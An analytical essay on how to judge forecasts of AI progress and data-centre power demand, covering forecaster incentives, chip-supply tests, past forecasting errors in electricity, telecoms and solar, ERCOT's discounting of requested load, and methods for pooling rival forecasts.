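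The evidence on funding is less one-sided than critics suggest. Open Philanthropy, a large donor now called Coefficient Giving, published one of the best-known models of very fast AI progress. It has also funded the Forecasting Research Institute, whose panels give some of the slowest forecasts in the field, so its money has not gone only to forecasters who expect fast progress. Sarma and colleagues relied on RAND's own income and on philanthropic gifts, and RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. The researchers thank Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Arvind Narayanan, a leading sceptic, for feedback.

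Safety forecasters also have reasons to give later dates. A false alarm damages their credibility, and those who want officials to listen may prefer a date that sounds respectable. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe an incentive to stay close to the consensus, which applies to safety forecasters as much as to bank economists.

Their best defence is that many of them publish their models and revise them in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project used a new model to predict that coding would be automated about three years later than it had previously forecast, and during 2026 it moved its dates earlier. Outsiders have also found faults in the published models, as the physicist who writes as titotal did in June 2025. Few banks publish enough for outsiders to check their forecasts this way.

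Revisions in both directions are encouraging but don't prove that a forecaster is unbiased, because she could shade every forecast by two years and still move up and down with the news. A stricter check is whether her past revisions predict the direction of her next one. They shouldn't if she uses all her information honestly. Across the field, Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have mostly moved towards earlier dates. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the old forecasts were too late, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that forecasters have been exaggerating how close AI is. The run could also be the result of forecasters following one another.

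When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take them. As with Anthropic and the Pentagon, this is good evidence that he believes what he says, but only weak evidence that he is right.

### Forecasts that create their own evidence

Some evidence for AI forecasts comes from people who have already accepted those forecasts. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the more informative signals, because investors are risking their own money. They also observe that compute-based forecasting models increasingly shape investment. If an investor buys data centres because of a forecast, and the forecaster then cites that investment as support, the forecast and the investment should count as one piece of evidence. Before treating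 a bank's spending forecast and a cloud company's budget as separate evidence, an analyst should ask whether either was an input to the other.

Chip sales forecasts can also be circular when a chipmaker funds its own customers. According to Fakti.bg, companies that Nvidia has backed could provide about a quarter of its revenue next year. Nvidia's sales forecast would then depend partly on its own decisions about whom to fund, and it would be less reliable if Nvidia stopped investing.

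Sarma and colleagues point out that most evidence of AI speeding up AI research comes from researchers at the leading developers, who have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution, and that the most informative data stays inside the companies. Self-reports can mislead even without an incentive. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

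A forecast can also change the outcome, which Sarma and colleagues list among the field's limitations. If a utility believes a high forecast and builds enough power plants, data centres that would otherwise have waited years for a connection can be built, and the forecast comes true. Fisher and Severini describe how belief in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first, which could make it arrive sooner. Warnings that it will arrive early can delay it if governments respond by slowing development.

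A self-fulfilling forecast is as useful as any other for estimating capacity in 2030. It is more dangerous for investors deciding whether to fund the build-out, because a forecast that comes true when they believe it gives them no reason to expect customers. When a warning seems to have failed, an analyst should similarly ask whether anybody acted on it.

### How much to discount a motivated forecast

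A motive reduces the information in a forecast, but it doesn't turn the forecast into evidence for the opposite. Suppose an investor thinks high and low demand are equally likely. A disinterested analyst would publish a high forecast 90% of the time if demand is going to be high and 20% of the time if it is going to be low. On seeing her high forecast, the investor should raise the probability of high demand from 50% to 82%:

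probability of high demand = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%

Now suppose the analyst works for a chip maker and would publish a high forecast 60% of the time even if demand is going to be low. The same forecast then raises the investor's probability of high demand only to 60%. If she would publish it whatever she knew, the investor has learned nothing and should stay at 50%. The probability should not fall below 50% in any of these cases.

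A forecast that goes against its author's interest is stronger evidence. If the chip maker's analyst publishes a low forecast 10% of the time when demand will be high and 40% of the time when it will be low, then seeing a low forecast from her reduces the probability of high demand from 50% to 20%. Altman's warning would count as a forecast against his interest if he only wanted cheap chips, but he also has reasons to calm investors, which make the warning less informative.

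Rejecting every forecast whose author has a stake in the subject would leave very few, because almost everyone with detailed knowledge of AI works in the industry, invests in it or works professionally on its risks. If the author has published her assumptions, it is better to check them directly, because chip prices and construction costs don't depend on who made the forecast.

### Testing for bias

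The most useful thing to find out about a forecast is who pays if it is wrong. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft regardless of how much computing it uses. That is $252 billion, compared with the roughly $132 billion it had in cash and short-term investments in June. A company that expected demand to collapse wouldn't sign such contracts, so they are better evidence of its beliefs than any interview. But if demand did collapse, Anthropic could lose only what it has, and its suppliers and lenders would bear the rest. The company also warns that the entire insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophe caused by AI.

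Forecasters in the electricity industry have sometimes borne almost none of the losses caused by their wrong forecasts. Around 1970, planners in the Pacific Northwest assumed that demand would keep growing 7% a year, and a public power agency in Washington State began building five nuclear plants. Demand fell far short of the forecast, the agency finished only one plant, and in 1983 it announced that it couldn't repay $2.25 billion in bonds. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the bonds lost nearly 90% of their value and that some households are still paying for the abandoned reactors.

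An analyst can also check whether a forecast changes with the audience. A utility may give one demand forecast to the regulator who approves its power plants and another to its shareholders, and an AI developer may give different revenue forecasts to lenders, chip suppliers and prospective employees. The comparison works only if the forecasts cover the same quantity and end year and were made at about the same time, because forecasters should change their numbers when they learn something new.

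A bet tests whether someone believes their prediction, much as a deposit tests whether a request is serious, as in Ohio. Mowshowitz quotes a forecaster named Charles, who had bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue wouldn't grow tenfold in 2026. Charles had expected to lose the money but now gives himself about a 30% chance of winning. His bet and estimate are more useful than Gary Marcus's remark, in the same article, that there isn't "a chance in hell" of Anthropic meeting its projections. Mowshowitz replied to Marcus by offering to bet if he would give suitable odds.

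In a bet on the end of the world, the person predicting it has to be paid in advance, because nobody could collect afterwards. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists at the start of 2030. Ignoring interest, he would break even if he gave the end of the world a 50% chance. But if he could invest the $100 at 5% a year above inflation, it would grow to $189 by 2030, and he would break even at a probability of about 6%. Analysts who ignore interest can therefore greatly overestimate the probability that a long-dated bet implies.

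A reader should find out who funded the forecast and which result the funder would have preferred, then look for evidence the funder couldn't influence. The Bulletin's article on data centres was published with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and its author works for a consultancy that advises the energy industry. London Economics International worked for opponents of new gas plants. Neither funder could influence the evidence from Ohio, where developers withdrew their requests because of what a utility was going to charge them.

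## Testing forecasts against physical supply and past errors

An analyst can test a forecast without knowing what its author wanted readers to believe. She can compare what the forecast requires with what factories can supply, and check how similar past forecasts turned out. But each test also relies on assumptions, and one detailed supply test of data-centre forecasts was out of date within about a year.

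### From electricity demand to chips

London Economics International ran that test in July 2025 for the Southern Environmental Law Center. It calculated how many AI chips would be needed for US electricity forecasts to come true.

It began by adding up the data-centre forecasts of grid operators, utilities and planning agencies that together cover 77% of the US power sector, using the low end wherever a forecaster published a range. The total rises from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030, an increase of 57 GW.

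Next it estimated how much power one AI chip needs, including its share of storage, networking and cooling. The estimate rises from a little over 1,500 W in 2025 to just over 1,750 W in 2030 because manufacturers pack transistors more densely each year. These figures match the 700 W rating of Nvidia's H100, raised by 3% a year, divided by 0.59 to cover other computing equipment and multiplied by 1.2 for cooling and other building loads.

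Dividing the extra demand by the power per chip shows that the forecasts imply an average of 5.8 million chips a year, or about 35 million from 2025 to 2030.

The last step was to estimate supply. Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped 3.85 million data-centre graphics processors (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) in 2023. London Economics International let output grow by 19% in 2024, 11% in 2025, 10% a year until 2028 and 7.6% a year after that, which gives 7.9 million chips in 2030. All the chips made from 2025 to 2030 would then draw 63 GW:

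share of world supply needed = 57 / 63 = 90%

The United States had 42 GW of the world's 97 GW of data-centre capacity in 2024, and US customers provided 47% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year ending January 2025. London Economics International concluded that developers couldn't build everything in the forecasts, which fits the evidence that they file duplicate requests for power.

A forecast is impossible if it requires the US to take more than 100% of chip supply, but only implausible if it requires between 50% and 100%, because the US share can rise. That share was 31% of Nvidia's revenue two years earlier. If the missing quarter of the country grew as fast as the rest, the US increase would be 74 GW, or 117% of the supply that London Economics International expected. If that supply estimate was right, the forecasts could not come true even if no other country bought a chip.

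### What the factories delivered

Most of the choices in the calculation favoured the electricity forecasts. London Economics International used low estimates of demand and growth rates from the high end of industry sources' range, so its client's interest doesn't explain the result. The problem was that these growth rates were mostly for semiconductors in general. AI chip production can grow much faster than the rest of the industry by taking over factory capacity that used to make other products.

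CIO Dive reported that AI chip capacity had grown by 6.1% a year over the past decade, but the source for that figure covers the whole semiconductor industry. Nvidia's accounts already showed much faster growth in AI chips. Its revenue from AI computing rose 163%, from $38.9 billion in its 2024 financial year to $102.3 billion in the next, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Price rises are unlikely to account for the gap between that increase and the 19% growth in output that London Economics International assumed for 2024.

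Later estimates of output confirm the problem. Epoch AI estimates sales for five chip designers, including Google, Amazon and Huawei, mostly from revenue and prices. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm that follows the electronics supply chain, forecasts 2027 shipments in *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026). It also gives growth rates, which can be used to calculate the 2026 figures.

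| | London Economics International, 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 5.1 million | About 7 million in the first nine months |
| AI chips in 2026 | 5.6 million | 15.8 million, of which 8.5 million are GPUs |
| AI chips in 2027 | 6.2 million | 26.0 million, of which 10.7 million are GPUs |
| Power per chip in 2025 | 1,500 W | 1,800 W on average; 3,000 W for Nvidia's B200 |

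The 7 million figure accounts for a March 2026 correction, listed in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, that cut the estimate for Amazon's main chip by more than 40%. The estimates are still rough, since most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central figure. For Nvidia alone, DIGITIMES's growth rate implies 7.7 million chips in 2026, and TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) cites an estimate of 8.2 million from the Taiwanese firm Fubon.

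The comparison for 2025 isn't like for like, because London Economics International left out the custom chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Nvidia and AMD sold about 3.6 million AI chips in the first nine months, an annual rate of 4.8 million, which is close to the 5.1 million in the table. But this agreement is partly luck. Epoch AI counts only about 1.3 million Nvidia AI chips in 2023, whereas London Economics International started from 3.76 million, a figure that evidently includes many smaller processors, and gave them all the power demand of an H100. Its starting point was almost three times too high for AI chips, and its growth rate was far too low. The two errors roughly cancelled in 2025, but the error in growth gets larger every year.

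The power assumption held up better. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling, which gives the 1,800 W average. Elsewhere it puts the overhead at roughly a factor of two, which would give about 1,450 W.

### Running the test again

The same electricity forecasts pass when tested against higher estimates of supply. The Goldman Sachs baseline includes 148 GW of new chips from 2026 to 2030, and Epoch AI's count implies about 17 GW for 2025. DIGITIMES's shipment figures, at 1,800 W per chip, come to 28 GW in 2026 and 47 GW in 2027. The last row of the table assumes that output stays at the 2027 level until 2030.

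| Supply estimate | New chips, 2025–2030 | Share needed for 57 GW | Share needed for 74 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Economics International | 63 GW | 90% | 117% |
| Goldman Sachs baseline | 165 GW | 35% | 45% |
| DIGITIMES to 2027, then flat | 233 GW | 24% | 32% |

Under the Goldman Sachs baseline, a national forecast would still use up nearly all of the current US share. The test still has some use, but it no longer shows that the 2025 forecasts are impossible. To test newer electricity forecasts, an analyst has to update both sides of the calculation.

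Chip supply can also be used to test the differing investment and safety-planning figures for 2030. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 GW of power. Adding DIGITIMES's figures for 2026 and 2027 raises the total to 105 GW. If output then grew by 25% a year, the rate Dean expects after 2027, the chips delivered by the end of 2030 would need about 330 GW. The AI Futures Project's later estimate of about 300 GW is therefore physically possible, while its earlier estimate of 435 GW would require faster growth.

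That result depends heavily on DIGITIMES. Its shipment figures imply 75 GW of new chips in 2026 and 2027 together, compared with 43 GW in the Goldman Sachs baseline. Lower power per chip explains some of the difference, but even at 1,450 W per chip, the same shipments would total 60 GW. The 2027 figure is also a forecast, and it may include chips that several suppliers each expect to sell to the same customer.

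Factories also need components other than processors, and DIGITIMES expects shortages of special glass fibre, the substrates that connect chips to circuit boards, the boards themselves and high-bandwidth memory. A good supply test uses the scarcest component, which may change from year to year. Delivered chips also don't add to capacity until they have a building and a power connection. High chip output therefore removes one objection to a high forecast but doesn't show that the forecast is right.

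### Forecasts that were too high

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the public power agency in Washington State that defaulted in 1983 had based its forecasts on twenty years of 7% growth, but the energy shocks of the mid-1970s broke that trend.

At 7% a year, demand doubles about every ten years. If growth drops to 2% just after planners commit to a power plant, a twelve-year forecast that assumed 7% will be 78% too high. The agency's mistake was expensive because it couldn't adjust its plans in time. A large gas plant still takes about four years from planning to operation, and the most recent US nuclear expansion took nearly two decades.

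Washington wasn't an isolated case. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) collects forecasts from 14 utilities and grid operators that produce about three-quarters of US electricity. From 2009 to 2023, their projections typically exceeded actual generation. In 2023, the same organisations forecast 26% growth over ten years, and Georgia Power forecast about 75%.

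This record is a reason to check utilities' forecasts, but demand was nearly flat in the years it covers. The Bulletin reports that US electricity use has risen by more than 4% since November 2022, more than in the previous 15 years. A utility that always predicts growth will look biased while demand is flat but may be right once demand starts to rise. Nvidia funded the work by Koomey and colleagues and, as a chip maker, has some interest in calming fears about electricity, though anyone can check the figures against the utilities' public filings.

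In the late 1990s, the telecoms industry widely believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is growth by a factor of 12.5 a year. The claim came from the network company UUNET, part of WorldCom, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in 1998. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman compared it with data from network operators and found that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but then slowed to roughly doubling every year.

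Odlyzko's *Internet traffic growth* (2003) puts US backbone traffic at about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996 and 20,000 to 35,000 at the end of 2000. If traffic had kept doubling every 100 days, it would have reached 37 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000.

A check against physical capacity could have exposed the error. The 37 million terabytes worked out to about 93 gigabytes a month for each of the world's roughly 400 million internet users in 2000, but a typical home modem running day and night could carry only about 18. Yet telecoms companies laid far more cable than they could use, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Investors lost their money even though traffic was doubling every year, so a real boom in AI use wouldn't by itself make current data-centre plans safe.

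The third forecast started from a wrong estimate of current electricity use. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in Forbes that the internet used 8% of US electricity, that computers as a whole used 13%, and that the digital economy could use half within about a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the estimate's components and found many far too high. For example, Mills had assumed that a home computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 W, several times the actual figure.

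The laboratory's own estimate was about 2% for office and network equipment, or 3% including telephone equipment and the energy used to manufacture electronics. The forecast also proved wrong. Data centres' electricity use roughly doubled from 2000 to 2005 but hardly grew from 2010 to 2018 because efficiency improved so much, as Koomey and colleagues describe. In 2020, data centres used about 2% of US electricity.

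### Forecasts that were too low

The IEA's solar power projections are the best-known example of forecasts that were too low. Its main scenario in 2010 projected that the world would reach 180 GW of solar capacity in 2024. The world reached that level around January 2015 and had about 2,200 GW by the end of 2024. For years, the IEA projected that yearly installations would level off, but they kept rising as panels became cheaper.

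The 2010 scenario assumed only the policies that governments had adopted or announced, so stronger policies explain part of the gap. But the same error recurred in edition after edition, which suggests that the model underestimated how far costs would fall as production grew. The IEA's data-centre figures aren't necessarily too low as well, because efficiency gains can reduce electricity use even when AI spreads quickly.

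Stock analysts, who tend to overestimate profits, have underestimated capital spending. Goldman Sachs reported in December 2025 that, at the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected the largest cloud companies to increase capital spending by about 20% that year. The actual increase was more than 50% in both years. Reducing the analysts' forecasts to allow for optimism would have made the error worse. One likely explanation is that analysts follow companies' stated budgets, which the companies kept raising during the year.

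Forecasters have also underestimated progress on many AI tests. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI would reach by June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected 12.7%, and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition systems could resist deliberate attempts to fool them, where they expected 70.4% and the result was 66.6%.

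The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found a similar pattern when it checked forecasts from its 2022 tournament. Its 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, gives the probabilities participants had assigned to outcomes that occurred by mid-2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
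| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters expected an Olympiad gold around 2035 and the experts around 2030, but AI systems achieved it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated that progress, but they overestimated progress on two climate technologies, clean hydrogen and removing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

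Another FRI study, on biological risk, asked experts and superforecasters when AI would match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most didn't expect this before 2030, but that forecast was out of date almost immediately. FRI and the test's developers found that a model from April 2025 had already matched the team.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared events in 2025 with the *AI 2027* scenario for that year. It estimated that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as how people would use AI agents, were roughly on schedule.

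A pace of 65% means that nine months of actual progress covered about six months of the scenario. For example, in the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, in mid-2025, but the best published scores that August were about 75%. The scenario also had AI scoring 65% on OSWorld, which tests ordinary computer tasks, in mid-2025, but AI reached that score in November.

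The group's August 2026 comparison gave a pace of 70–90%. If this range covers the whole period since April 2025 and uses similar measures, progress must have sped up in 2026. The pace was 65% in the first nine months, so an average of 80% over all 16 months requires about 99% in the last seven. The ends of the range would require 76% and 122%.

These grades have two weaknesses. The forecasters graded themselves, and they had to decide how to combine measures as different as test scores and revenue. The scenario was also faster than the forecasters' median forecasts when they published it, so a pace below 100% shows that the scenario has been too fast so far, but not that their median forecasts were. To score those forecasts, an analyst needs the probabilities they gave for each date.

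The later milestones in *AI 2027* are harder to judge from the record so far because the forecast depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research, mostly after 2025. A forecaster could be right about test scores in the first year and wrong about that speedup, or the reverse.

### Scoring errors fairly

Percentage errors make low forecasts look better than high ones. A forecast ten times too high has an error of +900%, while one ten times too low has an error of −90%. Logarithms treat the two equally:

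log error = ln(forecast / outcome)

This is 2.3 for the high forecast and −2.3 for the low one. Dividing it by the number of years between forecast and outcome also makes short forecasts comparable with long ones.

| Forecast | Years ahead | Forecast divided by outcome | Log error | Equivalent ratio per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic doubling every 100 days, 1996–2000 | 4 | About 1,400 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
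| IEA solar capacity in 2024 | 14 | 0.08 | −2.5 | 0.84 |
| Cloud companies' capital spending, 2024 and 2025 | 1 | 0.80 or less | −0.22 or lower | 0.80 or less |

Per year of forecast, the analysts' error on capital spending was at least as large as the IEA's error on solar power. It looks smaller only because the analysts were forecasting one year ahead. Test scores can't exceed 100%, so they need a different scale, such as the odds (the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones). The forecast odds were too low by a factor of 7 for MATH and 1.6 for MMLU.

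A single-number forecast also leaves out how confident the forecaster was. Suppose AI capacity turns out to be 250 GW in 2030. One forecaster had a median of 150 GW with a log standard deviation of 0.5, and another had a median of 170 GW with a log standard deviation of 0.1. The second median was closer, but the second forecaster had almost ruled out 250 GW. The first forecaster's distribution gave that outcome about 200 times as much probability density, so the first forecaster scores better under a rule that rewards the probability assigned to what happened.

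### What a record can support

The same rule applies to FRI's four AI questions. All four results depended on language models improving quickly at about the same time. If the questions were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column of the table. The experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. If the four results count as a single observation, the ratio is only the typical one for a single question, about 3 to 1.

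Even strong evidence about the near term may be little help in forecasting distant events. FRI found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term existential risk, so that accuracy gave no reason to prefer high or low estimates. Someone can predict next year's test scores by extending a trend, but forecasting the economic effects of AI in 2050 also requires a view on institutions, competition and whether the trend continues.

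Selected cases are even weaker evidence, because people remember Washington's reactors and the IEA's solar projections for the size of their errors. AI sceptics can cite the reactors and enthusiasts can cite solar power, but neither example shows how often such forecasts fail. Koomey and colleagues' collection of utility forecasts is better evidence because it includes forecasts that people have forgotten. To build a similar record for AI, an analyst would choose the type of forecast and the period before looking at the results, then include every forecast that meets those criteria.

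A good record of past errors can justify correcting a forecast, but the size of the correction is usually uncertain. Suppose ten comparable forecasts were too low by an average of 0.2 on the natural log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The best correction is to multiply the next forecast by 1.22. But with only ten cases, the 95% range for that multiplier runs from 0.92 to 1.63, so the forecaster may not be biased at all. The two years of capital-spending errors are a much smaller sample, and both years come from the same boom. They are a good reason not to cut next year's consensus automatically, but an investor can't use them to judge whether a forecast for 2030 is too low.

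## When to combine competing forecasts and when to keep them apart

An analyst who has checked several forecasts against supply and past errors will usually still have more than one number. Averaging them helps if the forecasters agree on how the world works and differ only because their estimates are imprecise. If they disagree about how the world works, the average can be a figure that none of them thinks likely. So before averaging, she should remove forecasts that repeat others, correct those with a known bias, and then determine which kind of disagreement remains.

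### Counting each source once

Averaging a forecast with a repeat of it counts the same opinion twice. Suppose a consultancy forecasts 100 GW of AI capacity, a bank reprints the figure, and another organisation forecasts 400 GW. The geometric mean (the average on a log scale) is 159 GW with the reprint and 200 GW without it.

Overlap is often only partial, because forecasters share some inputs and not others. If n equally good forecasts have errors that correlate with one another at r, they are worth fewer independent ones:

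effective number of forecasts = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Five bank forecasts that all start from Nvidia's sales guidance might have errors that correlate at 0.8. Together they would be worth only 1.2 independent forecasts.

A forecast can also add new evidence about one year while mostly repeating other forecasts about another. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, forecasts data-centre demand for ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid. Its figures up to 2027 rely on checks of individual projects, since any data centre that opens by then must already be in planning. For later years, it takes national growth from the IEA, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the research firm BloombergNEF, and estimates Texas's share with a statistical model. An analyst who already has the IEA's forecast therefore learns much more from the paper about 2027 than about 2035.

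### Discounting by realisation rate

The simplest correction for a known bias is to multiply the forecast by a realisation rate, the share of a requested or announced quantity that actually appears. ERCOT needed such a correction because rules that followed a 2023 Texas law made it accept projects without a signed contract if an officer of the local power-line company vouched for them in a letter. Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, told ERCOT's board that the data-centre demand these companies forecast for 2030 had risen from 30 GW to 78 GW within a year, and proposed three adjustments.

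| Adjustment | Basis |
|---|---|
| Delay every new large project by 180 days | Projects due in 2022–2024 started about 220 days late on average |
| Count data centres at 49.8% of the power requested | Data centres due in 2022–2024 drew this share |
| Count projects backed only by an officer's letter at 55.4% | This share of the load due in 2024 was in service by February 2025 |

*2025 RTP Load Update* (Haesler, 2025) multiplies the percentages. In its example, a 100 MW data centre with only a letter counts as 100 × 0.554 × 0.498, or 27.6 MW.

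ERCOT uses different discounts for different purposes. When planning transmission lines, it guarded against building too few by dropping the delay and counting projects with contracts in full. This gave a peak demand of 150–156 GW in 2031, compared with 218 GW before any discount. When forecasting its fee income, it guarded against a shortfall by assuming a full year's delay and counting projects with letters at 20%, so the data centre in Haesler's example would contribute a tenth of the energy it requested. An analyst who wants to pool ERCOT's forecast with others has to find out which version she has.

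The 2025 percentages appear to be the latest ERCOT has published, but they no longer determine its main forecast. In April 2026 the undiscounted forecast reached 368 GW for 2032, which ERCOT called "not a prediction of what will be built". ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered regulators a choice between a new realisation rate, based on computing projects due by March 2026, and a count of projects that had met stricter entry conditions. The regulators chose the count in June, according to ERCOT's monthly report.

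The count comes from Batch Zero, ERCOT's first joint study of large power users. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the preliminary results from September: 66.4 GW of mature projects, 127.9 GW that still need study, and 302.2 GW that ERCOT excluded. Only the mature projects enter the adjusted forecast, so ERCOT now counts about 13% of the requested power in full and the rest at zero. These figures may change. In August the Texas governor ordered an audit of data centres, and ERCOT expects to present the findings on 17 December 2026.

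Some evidence suggests that discounting works. Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026) gives an undiscounted forecast for 2026 of up to 112 GW and an adjusted one of 90 to 98 GW. By November, the grid's record demand was a little over 90 GW. But one year of data isn't enough to tell whether the individual percentages are right, and there are several objections to them.

Rosenberg and colleagues, two of whom work at ERCOT, object that it took rates from projects due in 2022–2024 and applied them to projects due as late as 2032. Later projects have more time to run into trouble, so a smaller share of them will probably be built. Their own forecast stays close to ERCOT's 2025 forecast until 2027 and then grows much more slowly.

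ERCOT's method may also lower the forecast too much by counting the same shortfall twice. If a project due in December 2024 started 220 days late, in July 2025, ERCOT would have recorded it as missing in February, lowered the rate for all similar projects, and then delayed those projects by 180 days. The two percentages may also overlap if some of the load is missing from projects with letters because data centres use less power than they request.

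Data centres' tendency to draw less power than they request is also a reason to doubt the new count. Rosenberg and colleagues examined 54 data centres in Texas, including cryptocurrency mines, and found that peak demand levelled off at 40% to 50% of the approved connection after about two years. If the mature projects in Batch Zero also drew only 49.8% of the 66.4 GW they requested, their demand would be 33 GW.

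A realisation rate can also change because people know about it. Developers who expect ERCOT to halve their requests can ask for twice as much. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that the governor-elect has promised a moratorium. If she keeps that promise, rates from years when Texas welcomed data centres may not hold. Outsiders will find it hard to calculate better rates, since developers had agreed to publish data for only six of more than 400 projects by early December.

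### Noise or rival models

Once the duplicates are gone and the known biases corrected, an analyst can test whether chance could explain the remaining gap. If two independent forecasts have medians m₁ and m₂ and log standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the gap in standard deviations is:

|ln(m₁ / m₂)| / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Two forecasts with medians of 100 and 400 GW, each with a log standard deviation of 0.3, are 3.3 combined standard deviations apart on the log scale. If both estimated the same quantity and had accurate error bars, a gap that large would occur only about once in 900 cases. Either the forecasters have badly understated their uncertainty or they are using different models of the world.

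The test is less decisive for the published 2030 figures. The investment and energy forecasts for AI capacity are around 150 GW, and the AI Futures Project's later estimate is about 300 GW. If both had a log standard deviation of 0.3, the gap would be 1.6 times the standard deviation of their difference, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. But most publishers don't state a spread, so the analyst also has to look at the reasoning behind each figure.

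Exchanging inputs is a better test if the models are public. When Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put superforecasters' inputs into a published model of AI timelines, most of the disagreement remained. Sarma and colleagues advise finding out whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. New data may settle a disagreement about facts, but one about theories can persist through years of new data. A difference in values shouldn't change a forecast, so if it has, the number is probably a planning figure.

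### Two ways to pool

Pooling combines several probability distributions into one. A linear pool averages the probability densities, with weights that add up to 1:

f(x) = w₁ × f₁(x) + w₂ × f₂(x)

A logarithmic pool multiplies them, using the weights as powers, and divides by a constant C that makes the total probability 1:

f(x) = f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ / C

With equal weights, the two methods give very different results for the forecasts of 100 and 400 GW.

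| | Low forecast | High forecast | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 GW | 400 GW | 200 GW | 200 GW |
| Mean | 105 GW | 418 GW | 262 GW | 209 GW |
| Middle 80% of the distribution | 68–147 GW | 272–588 GW | 78–515 GW | 136–294 GW |
| Chance of 150–267 GW | 9% | 9% | 9% | 66% |
| Chance of more than 300 GW | 0.01% | 83% | 42% | 9% |

Both pools have a median of 200 GW, the geometric mean of the two forecasts. But 200 GW is 2.3 standard deviations from each forecaster's median, so the low forecaster gives only about a 1% chance of exceeding it, and the high forecaster gives about a 1% chance of falling below it. The logarithmic pool is a single bell curve (on a log scale) around 200 GW, so it gives a 66% chance to a range that each forecaster gives only a 9% chance.

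The linear pool keeps both peaks, one near 100 GW and one near 400 GW. It is the right description for someone who thinks one of the two models is correct but doesn't know which. Each model's weight is then the probability that the model is correct, and a good track record is one reason to give a model more weight.

Even a linear pool becomes misleading when its publisher reduces it to one number. A little evidence that raises the weight on the high forecast from 50% to 60% also raises the median from 200 to 299 GW. A clearer report would give two cases: a 50% chance that the low model is right, with capacity probably between 68 and 147 GW, and a 50% chance that the high model is right, with capacity probably between 272 and 588 GW. New evidence would then change only the weights. For example, evidence three times as likely under the high model would raise that model's weight from 50% to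 75%.

The choice between linear and logarithmic pooling matters most to people who plan for extremes. A safety planner who wants the 95th percentile would get 588 GW from the linear pool and 328 GW from the logarithmic one. If the high model is right, capacity has a 75% chance of exceeding 328 GW.

The logarithmic pool works better for forecasters who share a model and differ by chance, but the choice hardly matters in that case. For medians of 100 and 130 GW with the same spread, both pools have a median of 114 GW, and the middle 80% runs from 78 to 167 GW in the logarithmic pool and from 75 to 174 GW in the linear one. If any forecaster assigns zero probability to a range, such as anything above 300 GW, the logarithmic pool does too, whatever the others think.

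### Arguing instead of averaging

Forecasters with rival models can also try to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held a structured debate of this kind on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, with 22 participants chosen because they disagreed. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants were all specialists in relevant fields and the sceptics mainly superforecasters.

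The participants discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. They focused on questions that would have an answer by 2030. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was and what they would think about the risk by 2100 if that answer turned out to be correct.

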